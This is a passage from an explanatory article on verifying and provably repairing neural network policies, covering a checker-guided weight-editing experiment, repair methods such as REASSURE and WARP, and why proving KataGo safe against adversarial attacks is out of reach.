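2. The checker works out the optimal actions in every situation where the outcome is still open. The language model sees up to 200 situations in which the network misses them and edits the weights, for up to five rounds.
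3. The checker calculates the probability that the policy meets the requirement. If this is too low, the language model receives the figure, a sample of the network's decisions and one recorded episode, and edits the weights again.

The most difficult task involved a taxi on a 5×5 grid that had to deliver two passengers, one after the other. Its tank holds 10 units of fuel, and each action outside the gas station uses one. The requirement was that the taxi complete both jobs and, until then, never carry a passenger with less than 4 units of fuel. In one run, DeepSeek-V4-Pro's edits had these results:

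| Stage | Situations in which the network chose an optimal action | Probability of meeting the requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Network as first written | 37.9% | 1 |
| After edits towards optimal actions | 98.4% | 0 |
| After one edit using the checker's feedback | Not given | 1 |

The column for the share of optimal actions covers situations throughout the model, most of which the taxi never enters, while the probability column depends only on the situations the taxi reaches from the start. Suppose a model has 1,000 situations and the taxi's route passes through 40 of them. A network that errs in 621 situations still always finishes if they are all off the route, but one that errs in only 16 never finishes if one of those errors leaves the taxi without fuel on the way.

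A network can also fail when all its actions count as optimal. Gross counts an action as optimal if the taxi could still do as well as possible afterwards. Driving in circles past the gas station always meets this definition, because the taxi can still finish later. A network that did this forever would score 100% but never deliver a passenger. Either kind of failure could explain the drop to zero.

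If the policy faced an opponent, its errors off the route would matter too, because the opponent could steer it into them, as attackers do when they lead KataGo into forming a ring.

The final edit is encouraging because the language model had to work out which decisions had caused the failure from feedback that did not identify them. But this was the only one of 24 runs in which the checker's feedback led to a repair. In the other 23, the network met its requirement as first written, so the experiment gives little evidence of how often such repairs succeed. The language models also made a more basic mistake in 40 of 95 answers, giving the network the wrong shape, usually because a table of weights had one or two rows too many or too few.

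Gross then took six networks written for two taxi jobs, without the fuel requirement, and checked them on three jobs. All six had completed two jobs with certainty. Four also completed the third with certainty, and the other two never did. The original proofs were correct, but they covered only what the taxi did up to the second delivery.

The three-job model was the largest in the study, with 16,496 situations. The networks had two hidden layers of 32 units each. They were larger than Crayton's tiny networks, whose play an evaluator could also score exactly, but still very small compared with KataGo.

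### Computing weights that are certain to work

Provable repair sets a narrower goal. It guarantees what a network outputs for certain inputs, without following the game to see what happens next.

*Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks* (Sotoudeh and Thakur, 2021) explains its method with a tiny network that has one input and one output. The network's units are ReLUs, which pass positive numbers on unchanged and turn negative ones into zero, so a graph of its output consists of straight lines that meet at kinks. Changing a weight can alter the slope of a line and move a kink, which makes the effect hard to calculate.

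One method keeps two copies of the network. The original copy determines which units are switched on, and the edited copy calculates the output with those same units on. Edits therefore don't move the kinks in the network's function, and the output changes in proportion to any change within a single layer.

Suppose the output for input 0.5 is −0.5 and should lie between −1 and −0.8. If a is the change to the relevant weight, the requirement is

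−1 ≤ −0.5 − 0.5a ≤ −0.8

so a must lie between 0.6 and 1. A larger network has many such inequalities, and a standard method called linear programming finds the smallest change that satisfies them all, or proves that no change to that layer can.

To guarantee the output over a whole range of inputs, the method only has to check the ends of each straight line, since the values in between cannot go beyond them. The table compares a repair at two points with a repair of the whole range. The first was meant to bring the output between −1 and −0.8 at input 0.5 and between −0.2 and 0 at input 1.5. The second was meant to keep it between −0.8 and −0.4 everywhere from 0.5 to 1.5:

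| Input | Original output | After the two-point repair | After the range repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.8 | −0.4 |
| Just below 1 | −1 | −1.6 | −0.8 |
| Just above 1 | −1 | −0.47 | −0.8 |
| 1.5 | −1 | −0.2 | −0.7 |

Both repairs do what they promise. But the two-point repair makes the output jump at input 1, where nobody had asked for a change.

Sotoudeh and Thakur also repaired a network of 13,350 weights that advises aircraft on how to avoid collisions. The repair took 21 seconds and guaranteed safe advice on ten flat slices through the space of possible encounters. It was limited to slices because the space has five dimensions and the method for finding the kinks worked only in one or two. Outside the slices there was no guarantee, but in tests the repair fixed 5,176 of 5,466 other known errors and broke none of 5,466 correct answers.

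Other repairs did more damage. One image-recognition network misclassified most of a set of 752 pictures. A repair made it classify all of them correctly but lowered its accuracy on ordinary pictures by 5.3 percentage points. *Sound and Complete Neural Network Repair with Minimality and Locality Guarantees* (Fu and Li, 2021) applied the method to a smaller collision-avoidance network, and in three of four tests the repair broke 4% to 8% of the correct regions that were checked.

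Fu and Li's method, REASSURE, adds a small patch network without changing the original weights. The patch is active in the faulty region, where the original network's output is a single linear function of its input, and fades to zero just outside it. They prove that a patch that fades quickly enough leaves distant regions unchanged and doesn't break any correct neighbouring region. However, *Safe Robot Learning in Assistive Devices through Neural Network Repair* (2023) reports that REASSURE made a network perform significantly worse inside the repaired regions.

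A patch this local would probably help little against the cyclic attack. Moving one stone may put the position in a different region of KataGo's network, so the patch could correct the position from the lost game but not the next one the attack produces.

*WARP* (Hsu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) shows that a repair guaranteed to work on listed examples can still fail often on others. Hsu and colleagues repaired small language models that had misclassified deliberately altered sentences. The repaired models got every listed failure right and kept their answers on a list of protected examples. On new altered sentences they were right only 44% to 69% of the time, though this was better than before the repair. Accuracy on ordinary text fell from 98–99% to 84–93%. Without the protected examples, it fell to almost zero.

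For a game, the main difficulty is knowing which outputs to require. *Repairing Neural Networks for Safety in Robotic Systems using Predictive Models* (2024) notes that provable methods handle only explicit limits on a network's output. A developer can require KataGo to choose a certain move in a certain position, but "do not lose this ring" depends on many later moves by both players. Provable repair can therefore guarantee moves that somebody already knows are right. The method of Lyu and colleagues starts from the outcome, but it then retrains the network, which guarantees nothing about the network's later behavior.

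### Why a proof for Go is out of reach

Go has about 2 × 10¹⁷⁰ legal positions. A computer that checked a trillion positions a second for the age of the universe would get through roughly 4 × 10²⁹. Holding KataGo's moves constant would rule out many positions, but even if it halved the exponent, 10⁸⁵ would remain, still far more than the computer could check. Even a 4×4 board has about 24 million legal positions, not far below the 31 million situations that exhausted computer memory in the Pokémon endgame.

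Methods that analyse the network directly don't need to list positions, but they struggle with large networks. A 2025 contest for such methods included two vision transformers. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) reports that their designers greatly reduced the number of layers and attention heads because transformers are so hard to verify. KataGo's strongest network in the autumn of 2026 was also a transformer, but its designers had not shrunk it to make verification easier.

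Faster computers would not solve the problem of choosing what to prove. One patch to KataGo enforced in code a rule against passing too early. KataGo followed the rule in every game, but the next attacker beat it by capturing a large ring of its stones. A proof that KataGo never loses a large ring would not have ruled out the gift attack, which doesn't need one. Proving that KataGo never loses a game it could have won would rule out every such attack, but it would amount to proving that KataGo plays perfectly.

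### Guarantees for part of a game

A developer could still prove whether KataGo saves its ring in a local fight by checking every sequence of moves by the attacker. A fight over 12 points, each empty, black or white, has at most 3¹² = 531,441 arrangements, before counting whose turn it is and any ko. With 20 points the number rises to about 3.5 billion, so this would work only for small fights or the last stage of larger ones.

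Such a proof assumes that nothing elsewhere on the board matters. But a player can move elsewhere to threaten something more valuable than the ring, as Pelrine did when he attacked stones connected to it. KataGo's network also takes the whole board as input, so a distant stone could change its move in the fight. The proof would hold for only one arrangement of the other stones, and the developer would have to repeat it for others.

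Benson's algorithm, which KataGo's pass rule uses, doesn't have this weakness, because a pass-alive group is safe whatever happens on the rest of the board. But few groups are pass-alive in the middle of a game.

Abstraction, which treats similar situations as one, can extend a proof to more cases. In the bridge example, Gross replaced one bridge's ten condition ratings with three broad categories in the network's input. The probability of failure changed only from 3.547% to 3.542%, so that bridge's exact rating mattered little to the policy's safety. For Go, an abstract model might describe a ring only by its liberties, its eyes and the state of the group inside. A checker could cover every combination of these up to some size, but the result would apply to real games only if the model included everything that can decide a fight. Ko threats and stones shared between two groups would be easy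 to miss.

In poker, safe subgame solving avoids some of these problems by proving only that a replacement strategy is no more exploitable than the old one. The equivalent for Go would be a proof that a repair to KataGo adds no weakness worse than its existing ones. To compare KataGo before and after the repair, a developer would need an upper bound on how much any opponent could win against each version, but training attackers gives only a lower bound.
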